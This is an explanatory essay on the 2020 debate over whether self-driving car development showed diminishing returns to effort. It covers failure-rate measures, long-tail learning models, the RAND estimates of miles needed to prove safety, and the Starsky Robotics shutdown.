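# Signs of slowing progress in AI applications: self-driving cars, diminishing returns to effort, and the 2020 debate over stalled fields

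## What diminishing returns to effort means, and how it is measured

In 2020, several people inside and outside the self-driving car industry argued that the technology required more and more money and work for smaller and smaller improvements. Some of them also suggested that if self-driving had stalled, the methods behind it might be reaching their limits in artificial intelligence generally.

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, an insider whose self-driving truck company Starsky Robotics closed in March 2020, wrote that the cost of improving AI systems was rising exponentially, according to Steve Crowe's *Starsky Robotics co-founder on self-driving truck shutdown* (2020). Tim Cross of *The Economist*, an outsider, cited delayed self-driving cars in *An understanding of AI’s limitations is starting to sink in* as an example of what machine learning might never achieve without another breakthrough. The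 opinion site Mind Matters concluded from Starsky's closure that deep learning had not improved exponentially, as everyone had expected it to, in *Star self-driving truck firm shuts; AI not safe enough soon enough* (2020).

In economics, returns diminish when each added unit of effort brings less than the one before. This is easier to measure for wheat, which has an agreed unit, the tonne, than for self-driving cars, where there are several reasonable ways to count both effort and results. The choice of measure can determine whether progress appears to be slowing or steady.

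### Driving automation in brief

The term "self-driving" covers two different products. With driver assistance, the car steers and brakes while a person watches the road and remains responsible. In driverless operation, nobody in the car can take over, and the car may be empty.

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving systems into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Level 0 is an ordinary car. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must keep watching. A Level 3 system does all of the driving for a while, but a person must be ready to take over when prompted. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person, because it can bring the car to a safe stop if a part breaks or if the car is about to leave the conditions the system was designed for.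 A Level 5 system would do the same on any road that a human can drive. No system had reached Level 5 by early 2026, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's guide to the levels, *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* (2026).

Engineers call the conditions a system's makers designed it for the operational design domain. A plainer name is the operating area, meaning the streets, weather and hours in which the system may work. A robotaxi, a self-driving car that the public can hail, is normally a Level 4 system with a limited operating area. Its makers can improve it by making it fail less often on the same streets or by extending it to harder ones, but extending it to harder streets may well make the failure figures worse.

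Companies usually reach driverless operation in stages. Under California's current rules, described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, an employee who sits in the car and can take control at any moment. It must then test without a driver before it can apply to run a commercial service. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. Each time the system hands control to the safety driver, or the safety driver takes it, counts as a disengagement.

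A car with no driver on board may still get remote assistance, in which staff elsewhere answer its requests for guidance. In one example from SAE International, a car has stopped in front of a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car that it can proceed. The car still does the driving, unlike in remote driving, where a person steers and brakes from a distance. The industry treats remote assistance as a normal part of the business. For example, AVSC (2026), a consortium of vehicle and technology companies, has published guidance on training the people who provide it.

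In 2020, much of the software in self-driving cars, especially the part that recognises what the cameras see, was built with supervised learning. People label many examples with the right answer, such as "cyclist" or "plastic bag", and engineers train a model on them until it correctly labels new examples of the same sort. The model can fail badly in situations unlike any in its training data. An edge case is a rare situation that the system was not prepared for, and the long tail is the very large number of situations that are each rare but together common.

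### Inputs and outputs

Anyone who says that progress is slowing has to name an input and an output. The input, effort, can be measured in money, staff, miles driven, labelled data or computing power, which grow at different rates. A company can keep the same number of engineers for five years while its computing bill grows tenfold. Computing power also gets cheaper, so a flat budget buys more of it every year. The returns to staff could therefore hold steady while the returns to computing power fall.

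The outputs differ even more. Accuracy is the share of decisions that a system gets right. The failure rate is the number of failures per mile, trip or decision, and the inverse of the per-mile rate is the distance between failures. Commercial outputs, such as rides sold, depend on much besides the quality of the driving. Carmakers' recent retreat from Level 3 is an example. According to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026), the driver is liable for a crash at Level 2, and the manufacturer is liable from Level 3 upward. Buyers had to pay €6,000 to €7,000 for a Level 3 system that worked only on certain motorways in good weather, and BMW is now dropping the feature from its 7 Series. Judged only by the number of cars on sale, the technology would seem to be in decline, even though regulators had recently raised the speeds at which such systems may work.

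Even "failure" needs a definition. Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, gives rough figures for human drivers in the United States in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019):

| Event | Miles of human driving per event |
|---|---|
| Minor "ding" | 100,000 |
| Accident reported to insurers | 250,000 |
| Accident reported to police | 500,000 |
| Accident with an injury | 1.5 million |
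| Fatality | 80 million |

The top and bottom rows of that table differ by a factor of 800, so saying that a car fails "as rarely as a human" means little unless the speaker specifies which row they mean.

For years the most widely available number for test cars was the count of disengagements, which California required companies to report. Templeton calls it a messy statistic. Safety drivers learn to take over whenever they feel uncomfortable, so many disengagements prevent nothing. In others the car would have done something odd but harmless, such as drifting out of its lane with nobody near, and in a few it would have hit something. The software also disengages by itself when an internal check fails, often when there is no danger. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, sorted these cases by replaying them in a simulator to see what would have happened if the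 driver had done nothing. Companies also differed in what they reported and in how hard their streets were to drive.

The California DMV has since abandoned the measure because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), the reports offered no meaningful insight into safety. The old rule covered every deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Companies must now report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck, along with the miles they drive. A large change in the old disengagement figures within one company, on similar roads and with similar instructions to its drivers, probably reflects something real, but the figures are a poor basis for comparing companies or fitting a precise curve.

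### Two laws

Suppose someone has chosen an input and has a decent measure of the failure rate. That rate could fall in many ways as effort rises, and two simple ones are enough to show why the differences matter.

The first is a power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor:

failure rate = k × effort^(−a)

Here k sets the starting point and a determines how steeply failures fall. Doubling the effort halves the failures if a = 1, but cuts them by only about 29% if a = 0.5. Engineers call a tenfold cut in the failure rate a "nine", because it turns 99% reliability into 99.9% and 99.9% into 99.99%. Under a power law, each nine multiplies the effort by 10^(1/a), which is 100 when a = 0.5 and 10,000 when a = 0.25.

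The other possibility is constant work per nine:

failure rate = k × 10^(−effort/c)

Now each nine takes the same added effort, c. Andrej Karpathy, who worked on self-driving at Tesla, described the job roughly this way, according to StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a machine-made summary of an interview with him.

To compare the two, we can make them agree at the start. Under both, one unit of effort gives one failure per 1,000 miles and the first nine brings the total effort to 100 units, so a is 0.5 and c is 99.

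| Miles between failures | Total effort under a power law | Total effort under constant work per nine |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 199 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 298 |

If a unit is $10 million, the company in this example has spent $1 billion by the second row. Under constant work per nine, the next nine takes a little under $1 billion more, an amount that large companies do spend. Under the power law, the next nine brings the total to $100 billion, and the one after that to $10 trillion. Nobody would pay that, so the company would have to find a different method, with a better k or a better a, or give up.

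A manager who knew only the first two rows could not tell which of these futures to expect. Intermediate readings would help. After 10 units of effort, the car would go about 3,160 miles between failures under the power law and only about 1,230 under constant work per nine, because gains come earlier under the power law. But making this comparison requires clean measures of both failures and effort over a long period, and in 2020 outsiders had neither for any self-driving company.

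Both laws are idealisations. Real development could follow one for a while and then the other, and a new sensor or training method could shift the whole curve. Under either law, enough effort brings the failure rate as close to zero as anyone likes. To say that a technology has "hit a wall" is to make the stronger claim that the failure rate stops falling at some level above zero, no matter how much effort is added.

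### How the choice of scale changes the verdict

The same improvement can look small or large depending on how it is measured. If a car improves from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 10,000, the share of its miles that pass without a failure rises by only 0.09 percentage points, from 99.9% to 99.99%. But the distance between failures grows tenfold, and a fleet that drives a million miles a day would go from 1,000 failures a day to 100.

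The figures Waymo reported for California show the same pattern. Robohub notes that Waymo's distance between disengagements nearly doubled in a year, from 5,600 miles to 11,000. The share of miles without a disengagement rose from about 99.982% to about 99.991%, or about 0.3 of a nine on a scale that counts nines. Measuring returns to effort would also require knowing what Waymo spent that year.

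People in this debate call returns "sublinear" when doubling the effort less than doubles the result. Measured by accuracy, returns look sublinear under both laws, because accuracy cannot go above 100%. Under constant work per nine, the effort that takes a system from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.9 of a percentage point. The same effort again adds 0.09, and then 0.009. The effort per percentage point rises tenfold at every step, so someone who thinks in percentage points could report that the work required was growing rapidly, even though each nine took the same amount of work. The two laws differ when returns are measured by the distance between failures. Under the power law with a = 0.5, doubling the effort multiplies the distance by only about 1.4, which is sublinear. Under constant work per nine, doubling the effort eventually multiplies the distance by far more than two.

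So a flattening accuracy curve is very weak evidence of a slowdown, because accuracy curves flatten under nearly any pattern of progress. A better test is to plot the logarithm of the failure rate against effort. If effort is on an ordinary scale, the plot is a straight line when each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, and a curve that levels off when the failure rate follows a power law. If effort is also on a logarithmic scale, the power law gives a straight line with slope −a.

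Sarah Constantin, a writer on AI trends, made this mistake in public and then corrected it, three years before the debate over self-driving cars. In January 2017 she collected performance records in games, image recognition, speech and language to see what deep learning had added. She found that progress in image recognition was slowing. Accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs used in a yearly competition, had jumped in 2012 with the arrival of deep learning and then levelled off. Using measurements by the Chinese company Baidu, she also concluded that returns to processing power in image recognition were sublinear, meaning that doubling the number of processors for a fixed training time would raise accuracy less than proportionally. She allowed that this might only mean that the problem was nearly solved.

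After readers objected, Constantin added a note at the top of the post saying she had been wrong. In a second post, in February, she explained that a classifier's accuracy score must flatten out as it approaches perfection, however fast its errors are disappearing. She now thought the better measure was the negative logarithm of the error rate. (In base ten, an error rate of 1% scores 2, and one of 0.1% scores 3.) On that scale, the ImageNet record from 2010 to 2016 looked like a roughly straight line with a jump in 2012. She then plotted six image-recognition benchmarks the same way. All except possibly one showed clear progress, and in some it was plainly linear.

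The possible exception was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. According to Constantin's first post, the best error rate was 0.7% to 0.8% in 1998 and about 0.4% five years later, but the next halving, to 0.21%, took more than ten years. Each halving is an equal step on a logarithmic scale, so progress slowed even on that scale, at least when measured against time. Since the scale can reveal a slowdown, there is good reason to trust it when it shows a straight line.

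The same problem had arisen less obviously in games, because the usual score for chess and Go programs, the Elo rating, is already logarithmic. In the formula that Constantin quotes, a 400-point difference corresponds to a tenfold ratio between the two players' expected scores. Chess programs had gained Elo points at a roughly steady pace for decades, so their progress can correctly be called either linear or exponential.

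Her correction addressed how output was measured but left a problem with how input was measured. She concluded from the straight lines that the marginal returns to processors and training data had been roughly constant. But her charts had years on the horizontal axis, and computing power had been growing exponentially over those years. If the error rate falls by a fixed fraction every time computing power doubles, the relationship is a power law. Each doubling brings the same gain on the logarithmic scale but takes twice as many additional processors as the last, so returns are constant per doubling but diminish with each added processor.

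Measuring returns also requires knowing how fast the input grew. A commentary at AI Impacts, a project that studies the pace of AI progress, points out that anyone who has underestimated the growth of computing power has overestimated the returns on it, and has probably also overestimated how long that growth can last. The same applies to money and staff at a self-driving company. If one company added a nine of reliability every three years with the same engineers and budget, and another did so while its budget grew a hundredfold each time, a chart of failures against years would look the same for both.

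## Why rare situations make each improvement harder

Engineers improve a self-driving car by driving it, finding where it fails, labelling examples of those failures, retraining the software on them and driving again. Common situations come up first, such as a car braking ahead or a pedestrian waiting at a crossing, and the engineers soon have thousands of examples of each. Once the car handles those, most of its remaining failures happen in rare situations.

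As a self-driving car improves, its engineers have fewer failures to learn from. Suppose a test fleet drives a million miles a week. At one failure per 1,000 miles, the engineers have 1,000 new failures to study each week. At one per 100,000 miles they have ten, and at one per 10 million miles they wait ten weeks for the next one, while paying for all the uneventful driving in between. Repairs also take longer to test. If the car fails in a situation that comes up once in 10 million miles, the engineers would need tens of millions more miles of road testing to see whether their repair worked.

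Labels for rare situations also have to be more accurate. Suppose one camera image in 10,000 shows a person lying in the road, and labellers wrongly mark one image in 1,000 as showing this. The false examples then outnumber the true ones by about ten to one. The same rate of mistakes would hardly matter for something that appears in half the images, like another car.

Rare events are hard to learn from even when they are in the data. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, by the University of Michigan engineers Liu and Feng (2022), explains why mathematically. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, each time in a direction estimated from a batch of examples. If only a fraction ρ of the examples bears on dangerous events, the rest contribute nothing to the right direction on average but still add noise. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of the estimate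 is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if only the relevant examples counted. If ρ is one in a million, engineers would need about a million times as many examples for an equally steady estimate. The proof assumes that ordinary examples are as noisy as dangerous ones. Liu and Feng think this is most plausible early in training, so the penalty may well be smaller later.

Before developers can train a network on only the relevant examples, they have to find them. Liu and Feng note that the network has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing, as well as from crashes. Laura Major, chief executive of the robotaxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1% of the data from its fleet was helpful, according to Tech Brew (2026). Motional built a machine-learning system, Omnitag, to search its recordings for the useful part. This saves a lot of labelling and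 training, but the system can't find an event that none of the cars has recorded.

### A simple model of the long tail

A toy model from *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021) illustrates how fast the returns could fall, though it doesn't describe any real car. Hutter wanted to know why the errors of large neural networks fall as a power law with more data.

Suppose that driving consists of separate types of situation, ranked from the most common to the rarest, and that the type at rank i turns up with probability

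p(i) = c × i^(−s)

where s is greater than 1 and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Statisticians call this a Zipf distribution, and the frequencies of words in a text roughly follow one. Suppose also that the car handles a type perfectly after one example and fails on every type that it hasn't met. Its failure rate is then the chance that the next situation is of a new type. A type with probability p(i) is still missing after N situations with probability (1 − p(i))^N, so

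failure rate = sum over all i of p(i) × (1 − p(i))^N

We can find out how this behaves without doing the sum. After N situations, the car has almost certainly met the types that are much more common than 1 in N, and has almost certainly not met the types that are much rarer. The boundary is at the rank where p(i) = 1/N, which grows in proportion to N^(1/s). The total probability of everything beyond rank i shrinks in proportion to i^(−(s−1)). Putting the boundary rank into that expression gives

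failure rate ∝ N^(−(s−1)/s)

With s = 2 the exponent is −1/2, and cutting failures tenfold takes 100 times the data. The most common type then makes up about 61% of driving and the hundredth about 0.006%, and adding up over all the types gives these figures:

| Situations met | Types learned, roughly | Share of driving made up of new types |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13 | 7% |
| 10,000 | 138 | 0.7% |
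| 1,000,000 | 1,380 | 0.07% |

With s = 1.5, the tail is heavier, the exponent is −1/3, and each tenfold cut in failures takes 1,000 times as much data. Both cases follow the power law described earlier, with a = (s−1)/s. Because a is always below 1, doubling the data removes less than half of the failures. Requiring 50 examples of each type instead of one would raise the amount of data about fiftyfold but would not change the exponent.

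How quickly failures fall with more data depends on how the probabilities of different situations are distributed. Hutter shows that if the probabilities fall exponentially with rank, failures fall as 1/N, so each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much data. If there is a fixed number of equally common types of situation, failures fall exponentially, and each additional nine takes the same amount of extra data.

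This argument depends mainly on the assumption that the car must learn each type of rare situation separately. A person who has never seen a sofa on a motorway knows to avoid it, because they have a general rule about large solid objects. A system with such a rule doesn't need separate lessons about sofas, ladders and mattresses. If one lesson covers a thousand rare types, the car will have far more chances to learn it than it would for any single type, and far fewer rare lessons will remain.

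Generalisation does not necessarily remove the power law, however. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) is a theoretical study that used artificial data in which rules build large features out of smaller ones, so that a network can recombine what it has learned. When the rules' frequencies followed a Zipf distribution, making some much rarer than others, the classification error eventually fell as a power law with the same exponent as in Hutter's model. This is probably because the network still had to see examples of each rare rule, however well it combined the ones it knew. When the task was to predict the next item in a sequence, the rarity of the rules did not change the eventual rate of improvement.

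The model therefore shows how rare situations could make each nine require many times more data than the last. The multiple depends on s, which the model doesn't determine. With s = 3, each nine takes about 32 times as much data as the one before, and with s = 1.2 it takes a million times as much. There is no agreed way to divide driving into types and count them, and a system that generalises better would in effect divide driving differently.

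### Koopman's heavy-tailed surprises

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had made a similar argument without assuming any particular distribution. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop, he imagined a car that encounters a dangerous surprise once every million miles and is tested for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, the engineers see every kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. But if there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the engineers see only about 1% of them. After they fix those, the car still encounters a surprise every 1.01 million miles, which is practically no improvement.

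The two cars start testing with the same failure rate, but they would differ in how often surprises repeat. With 100 kinds of surprise, an engineer who hadn't yet fixed anything would soon see the same problems again, while with 100,000 kinds, nearly every surprise in the billion miles would be new.

Koopman calls the usual method of testing self-driving cars "drive/fail/fix". In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a 2018 summary on his blog, Safe Autonomy, he argued that a heavy tail of surprises could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety this way. He calls this limit a ceiling, but in his example more driving would still help. It would take hundreds of billions of miles, so the ceiling depends on how much driving anyone can afford.

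Koopman has since extended the argument to situations in which nothing is unusual by itself. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he gives the example of a person standing with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and go on. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent training set has plenty of people, poles and stop signs, but it may not have enough examples of this combination. Twenty ordinary features that are each either present or absent make over a million combinations. This is a much bigger problem for a system that has to learn every combination than for one that understands what the parts mean, so the disagreement is again about generalisation.

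Koopman also doubts that engineers can always fix the problems they find. He cites a school district that tried to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses, without success. He speculates that bad behavior is harder to correct in end-to-end systems, in which machine learning covers the whole path from sensors to driving. He says developers need to catch enough edge cases that people will accept the remaining risk, but not every one. He thinks this is easily a decade away, if it is possible at all.

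One response is to collect data from far more cars. Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers, says in *Diagnosing the long tail* that it receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles, and that it has built one tool to search the uploads for rare failures and another to simulate similar scenes. These are the company's claims about its own product. In the toy model, going from 800 test cars to 8 million customers' cars would multiply the data by 10,000, which would add two nines if s = 2 and about 1.3 if s = 1.5, but another increase of that size would require 80 billion cars.

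Simulation avoids that limit, since a computer can generate a dangerous scene as often as engineers like. Koopman objects that it only tests things somebody has thought of. This seems too strong if he means whole scenes, because a simulator can combine familiar elements at random and turn up failures nobody had in mind, but it is true of the elements themselves. A simulator with no flooded roads won't show how the car drives through water, and if simulated pedestrians behave more sensibly than real ones, the results will make the car look safer than it is.

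The car can also stop safely and ask for help, as in the earlier example of the empty bag in the road. In the toy model, an unfamiliar situation then causes a failure only if the car doesn't recognize it as unfamiliar. A car that recognized nine out of ten would gain a nine of reliability without learning any new types of situation. But if the proportion stayed at nine out of ten, the gain would come only once, and the exponent would stay the same.

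Koopman sees the industry's use of remote assistants as an admission that training can't prepare cars for every rare situation. He has no objection to the assistants if four conditions are met. The car must detect when it needs help, which is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they haven't learned. The assistant must understand the scene, perhaps including what happened before the call, and must have enough time and control to act. The company must also keep the assistants' own mistakes rare, since a car that relies on a person to tell it whether a light is red can't check the answer. Koopman adds that an event such as a power cut could make many cars need help at once.

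### How many miles would prove that a car is safe

Even a company that had fixed enough of these problems would have to show that it had, and this is a separate cost. In 2016 two researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, calculated how much driving it would take. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If a car has a failure rate of F per mile, its reliability R is 1 − F, the chance of getting through a mile without a failure. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, give the number of miles n that it must drive without any failure to show, with confidence C, that it is at least that reliable:

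n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars fail at a rate below F per mile takes very nearly 3/F miles of driving without a failure. If F is the death rate per mile for human drivers, that means 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate therefore takes ten times as many miles to demonstrate, even if it was easy to achieve.

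People often quote a much larger figure from the same report, 8.8 billion miles. That is the distance needed to measure the cars' death rate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, if the true rate is about the same as for human drivers. This precision requires about 96 deaths, which would occur over 8.8 billion miles at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers requires a different calculation, in which Kalra and Paddock assume that the cars cause 20% fewer deaths. The cars would then need to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of passing the statistical test, and about 11 billion for an 80% chance. If they caused only 5% fewer deaths, they would need to drive 215 billion.

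| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for humans, given no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than for humans, if it is really 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

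One of the main replies, based on the right-hand columns, is that injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so a company can learn about them from a small fraction of the miles. But the company can't assume that the ratio of injuries and crashes to deaths is the same as for human drivers. A self-driving car might have very few minor collisions and still, on rare occasions, fail to see a pedestrian while driving at full speed.

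*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) points out a statistical problem with the RAND calculation and similar ones from Mobileye and Volvo. They use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes. This hardly affects the 11-billion-mile figure, because the car would cause about 99 deaths over that distance, but it matters a great deal for a car that is far safer than human drivers. For a car with 90% fewer deaths, RAND's formula gives about 70 million miles. Human drivers would cause less than one death over that distance, so even a perfect record would prove very little. An exact calculation gives such a car about a three-in-four chance of passing the 275-million-mile test. A large advantage over human drivers is therefore much easier to prove than a small one, though not as easy as the formula implies.

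Other critics object to the assumption of a 100-car fleet, which would take 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) called that figure silly because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day on 250 days a year would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company could prove with only a test fleet, before selling cars to the public. The proof was supposed to help regulators decide whether to allow 100,000 cars onto the road, so it can't depend on those cars already being there.

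The calculation also assumes that the car never changes. Koopman (2025) notes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that any software update or change in the roads might invalidate earlier driving experience, and that the human death rate varies with many factors. Lorenzo Strigini, whose message Jones was answering, works on software reliability at City St George's, University of London. He agrees with RAND's conclusion but thinks its starting point is unrealistic, because nobody builds a car with no reason to expect it to be safe. He and his colleagues prefer to ask how much a record of safe driving should add to the confidence engineers already have from design and testing. They conclude that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on that earlier confidence.

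Some of it can come from simulation, which Kalra and Paddock recommend as a supplement to road tests. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) describes a method that gives each simulated drive a safety score instead of counting crashes, then estimates the probability that the score drops below a threshold in ordinary traffic. The score can reflect how close the car came to crashing, so near misses also provide information. The accuracy of the estimate is still limited by the model of ordinary traffic, and Liu and Feng observe that most methods for steering simulations towards rare events work only for short scenes with a few other road users.

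### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, gave a less discouraging account of the work in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the transcript Patel published, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he described "a march of nines" in which every nine of reliability takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 and thought then that the technology was nearly ready. He estimated, without being sure, that the team went through two or three nines in his roughly five years at Tesla.

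Reliability is much easier to improve if each additional nine takes the same amount of work than if it follows the power law that the long-tail model produces. At a rate of two or three nines every five years, three more would take between five and seven and a half years of work. In the long-tail model with s = 2, three more would take a million times as much data.

Karpathy's estimate shouldn't be treated as a measurement, because it is a recollection and he didn't say what he was counting failures per, or how much Tesla's staff, data and computing grew in those years. It can still be consistent with the long-tail argument, because he was talking about work and the model describes situations met on the road. If the probabilities of the types of situation fall exponentially with rank, each nine takes ten times as much driving as the last, as Hutter showed, but engineers have to fix the same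 number of additional types each time. If the cars can gather the miles easily and the fixes take most of the labour, the engineers would see steady progress. With a Zipf distribution and s = 2, the number of types to fix would grow tenfold with each nine, and only generalisation could keep the work constant.

The work needed for each improvement can stay constant and still be very large. If engineers fix every surprise the first time they see it, each of Koopman's imaginary cars gains a nine of reliability every time it drives a fixed number of miles. That number is about 230 million for the car with 100 kinds of surprise and about 230 billion for the car with 100,000 kinds.

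Patel questioned whether the history of self-driving is still a guide to new AI applications. He suggested that much of that time went into basic perception and enough common sense to handle something slightly new, such as a person waving cars down a road. Large models trained on text and images now have some of these abilities, so the next application might need only the kind of effort it takes to move a working car to another city. Karpathy wasn't sure he agreed. He granted that the newer models generalise more, but said they remain fallible and have many gaps, and he didn't think anyone was getting "magical generalization" out of the box.

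## What companies reported about money, staff and results

Stefan Seltz-Axmacher's account is much bleaker than Karpathy's. He founded Starsky Robotics in 2015 to put trucks on American highways with nobody in the cab. Unlike Karpathy's employer, Starsky couldn't pay for years of steady improvement. When it closed in March 2020, Seltz-Axmacher explained why in a long post on Medium.

### Starsky's trucks and their rising cost

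Starsky's software had less to do than its rivals' software. According to FreightWaves' *What autonomous truck startups can learn from Starsky's failure*, the truck drove itself on the highway while a remote driver watched by video, and the remote driver took direct control on the streets at either end of the trip.

In February 2018, Starsky announced a seven-mile run on a closed road with nobody on board. In June 2019 it sent an empty truck along 9.4 miles of the Florida Turnpike, according to Produce Blue Book. Seltz-Axmacher said this was the first fully unmanned truck on a live highway. Starsky did this with about 30 engineers and, according to Gizmodo, three trucks.

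Before taking the safety driver out, Starsky looked for a long series of trips without a single disengagement. Seltz-Axmacher told the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking in a *Q&A* that after such a series, it was a good statistical bet that the next trip wouldn't need a driver either. By the RAND formula, 300 trips in a row without a disengagement would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one trip in 100 needs intervention. He also put the chance of a fatal accident on the unmanned run at one in a million, if FreightWaves is right that he meant fatal accidents. At the average American death rate, a human driver's risk over the same distance is about one in ten million. The run was an achievement, but even by the company's own estimate it was less safe than average human driving. He thought that driving the same stretch all day, every day would have taken a couple more years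 of work.

He first attributed the difficulty to the long tail of edge cases. In a passage that Crowe quotes, he wrote that the better a model gets, the harder it is to find new edge cases and the more accurate the data has to be. He had expected AI to improve exponentially, as computer chips had under Moore's law. Instead, the cost of improvement was growing exponentially, and supervised learning seemed to follow an S-curve, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens out.

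His post-mortem is good evidence that the long-tail mechanism is real, since his engineers had to search for the edge cases and pay for the labels. It is much weaker evidence about how fast costs rise, because measuring that would take several years of budgets and failure rates, not two unmanned runs on different roads.

The S-curve is also ambiguous, since accuracy flattens even when every nine takes the same amount of work. Seltz-Axmacher wrote that getting from "sometimes working" to statistically reliable took 10 to 1,000 times more work. If "sometimes" means nine times out of ten and "reliable" means all but one time in a million, the two are five nines apart. With constant work per nine, the whole job takes six times as much work as the first nine did. Under a power law with a = 0.5, it takes ten billion times as much. His range is a rough guess, but it is far closer to six than to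 ten billion.

He made a stronger claim in *Starsky Robotics Founder Discusses Future of Autonomous Trucking*, an article in the trucking newspaper Transport Topics. He said technology companies "have not made exponential progress even with exponential resources." Under a power law, a company whose effort grows tenfold every three years would see its failure rate fall by a constant factor every three years, which is exponential progress. If he was right, returns were worse than a power law, but nobody outside the companies had the failure rates to check.

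### comma.ai and Tesla

Seltz-Axmacher also compared Tesla with comma.ai, which sells a device that adds automatic steering and speed control to ordinary cars. As quoted in Image Sensors World's *Starsky Post-Mortem* (2020), he wrote that the S-curve was why comma.ai, with 5 to 15 engineers, had performance "not wholly different" from that of Tesla's autonomy team of more than 100. If ten times the staff makes almost no difference, both companies must be on the flat part of the curve.

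But the two companies had no common measure of performance. Both were selling driver assistance, where the driver corrects the system's mistakes and usually nobody counts them. Suppose one system makes a serious mistake every 10,000 miles and the other every 100,000. A reviewer who drives each for 1,000 miles has about a 90% chance of seeing no serious mistake from the first and a 99% chance from the second. The reviewer would probably call them equally good, even though the first makes ten times as many serious mistakes.

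The products also differed. Tesla's engineers were preparing for more than highway driving. *Taming the Tail*, by the venture capitalists Casado and Bornstein (2020), says they had collected a huge set of examples of strange stop signs. A team working on ten features may look unproductive when judged only on the one feature both companies sell. Headcount also leaves out computing power and data, and Tesla had far more cars on the road.

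Even if the two systems were equally good, comparing them wouldn't show what happens when one company grows, because a small company can start late and copy what others have learned. *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* (Casado and Wang, 2023) describes this as a general problem for leaders in AI, who pay for the research while followers catch up for a fraction of the cost. If that happened here, comma.ai's small team would reflect how cheap it is to catch up, and Tesla might still be able to afford its next improvement. And if both companies had reached a plateau with similar neural networks, that could be a limit of the method, and a different method might still do better.

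Seltz-Axmacher's other example was Starsky itself, which with only 30 engineers had become one of three companies to test unmanned vehicles on public roads. He explained elsewhere that a small team could hope to compete because Starsky ran its own trucks and could choose the easiest conditions. A typical truck drives for about eight hours a day or less, so an unmanned one could spend 10 to 15 hours parked at rest stops, waiting for rain or heavy traffic to pass. The comparison with larger teams therefore partly reflects the difficulty of the task each team chose.

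### Why investors turned Starsky down

Seltz-Axmacher called the limits of supervised learning the industry's biggest problem, but blamed Starsky's fate on timing "more than anything else". Starsky had raised about $21 million, while rivals TuSimple and Plus.ai had raised roughly $298 million and $200 million. A further $20 million round fell through in November 2019, and Starsky furloughed most of its staff. Trucking had been in recession for about 18 months, and Uber's and Lyft's IPOs had disappointed investors.

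The pandemic can't explain why the company's funding round failed in November 2019, but it may well have made the company harder to sell or rescue afterwards. It also widened the gap between rich and poor developers. Fortune's *Self-driving car companies hit the pandemic speed bump* (2020) contrasted carmakers, which had billions in cash, with startups, which had limited funds. A startup's closure in the spring of 2020 may therefore be better evidence of the state of its finances than of its software.

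Investors also disliked the business model. Starsky wanted to be a trucking company because trucking companies aren't good customers for technology, its founder wrote in a passage quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking's *Starsky Robotics Takes its Final Bow* (2020). He thought that selling them even perfect software would take years to become profitable. But he found that venture capitalists preferred a $1 billion business with a 90% margin to a $5 billion business with a 50% margin. A month before the post-mortem, Layoffs.fyi's *Starsky Robotics reportedly shutting down, lays off majority of staff* (2020) attributed the failed round to worries about a low-margin business that had to own a lot of equipment. Schlegel, another Starsky insider, said much the same in Overdrive's *'Venture capital is a little fickle'*. The investors' objection would have applied even if the software had been improving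 quickly.

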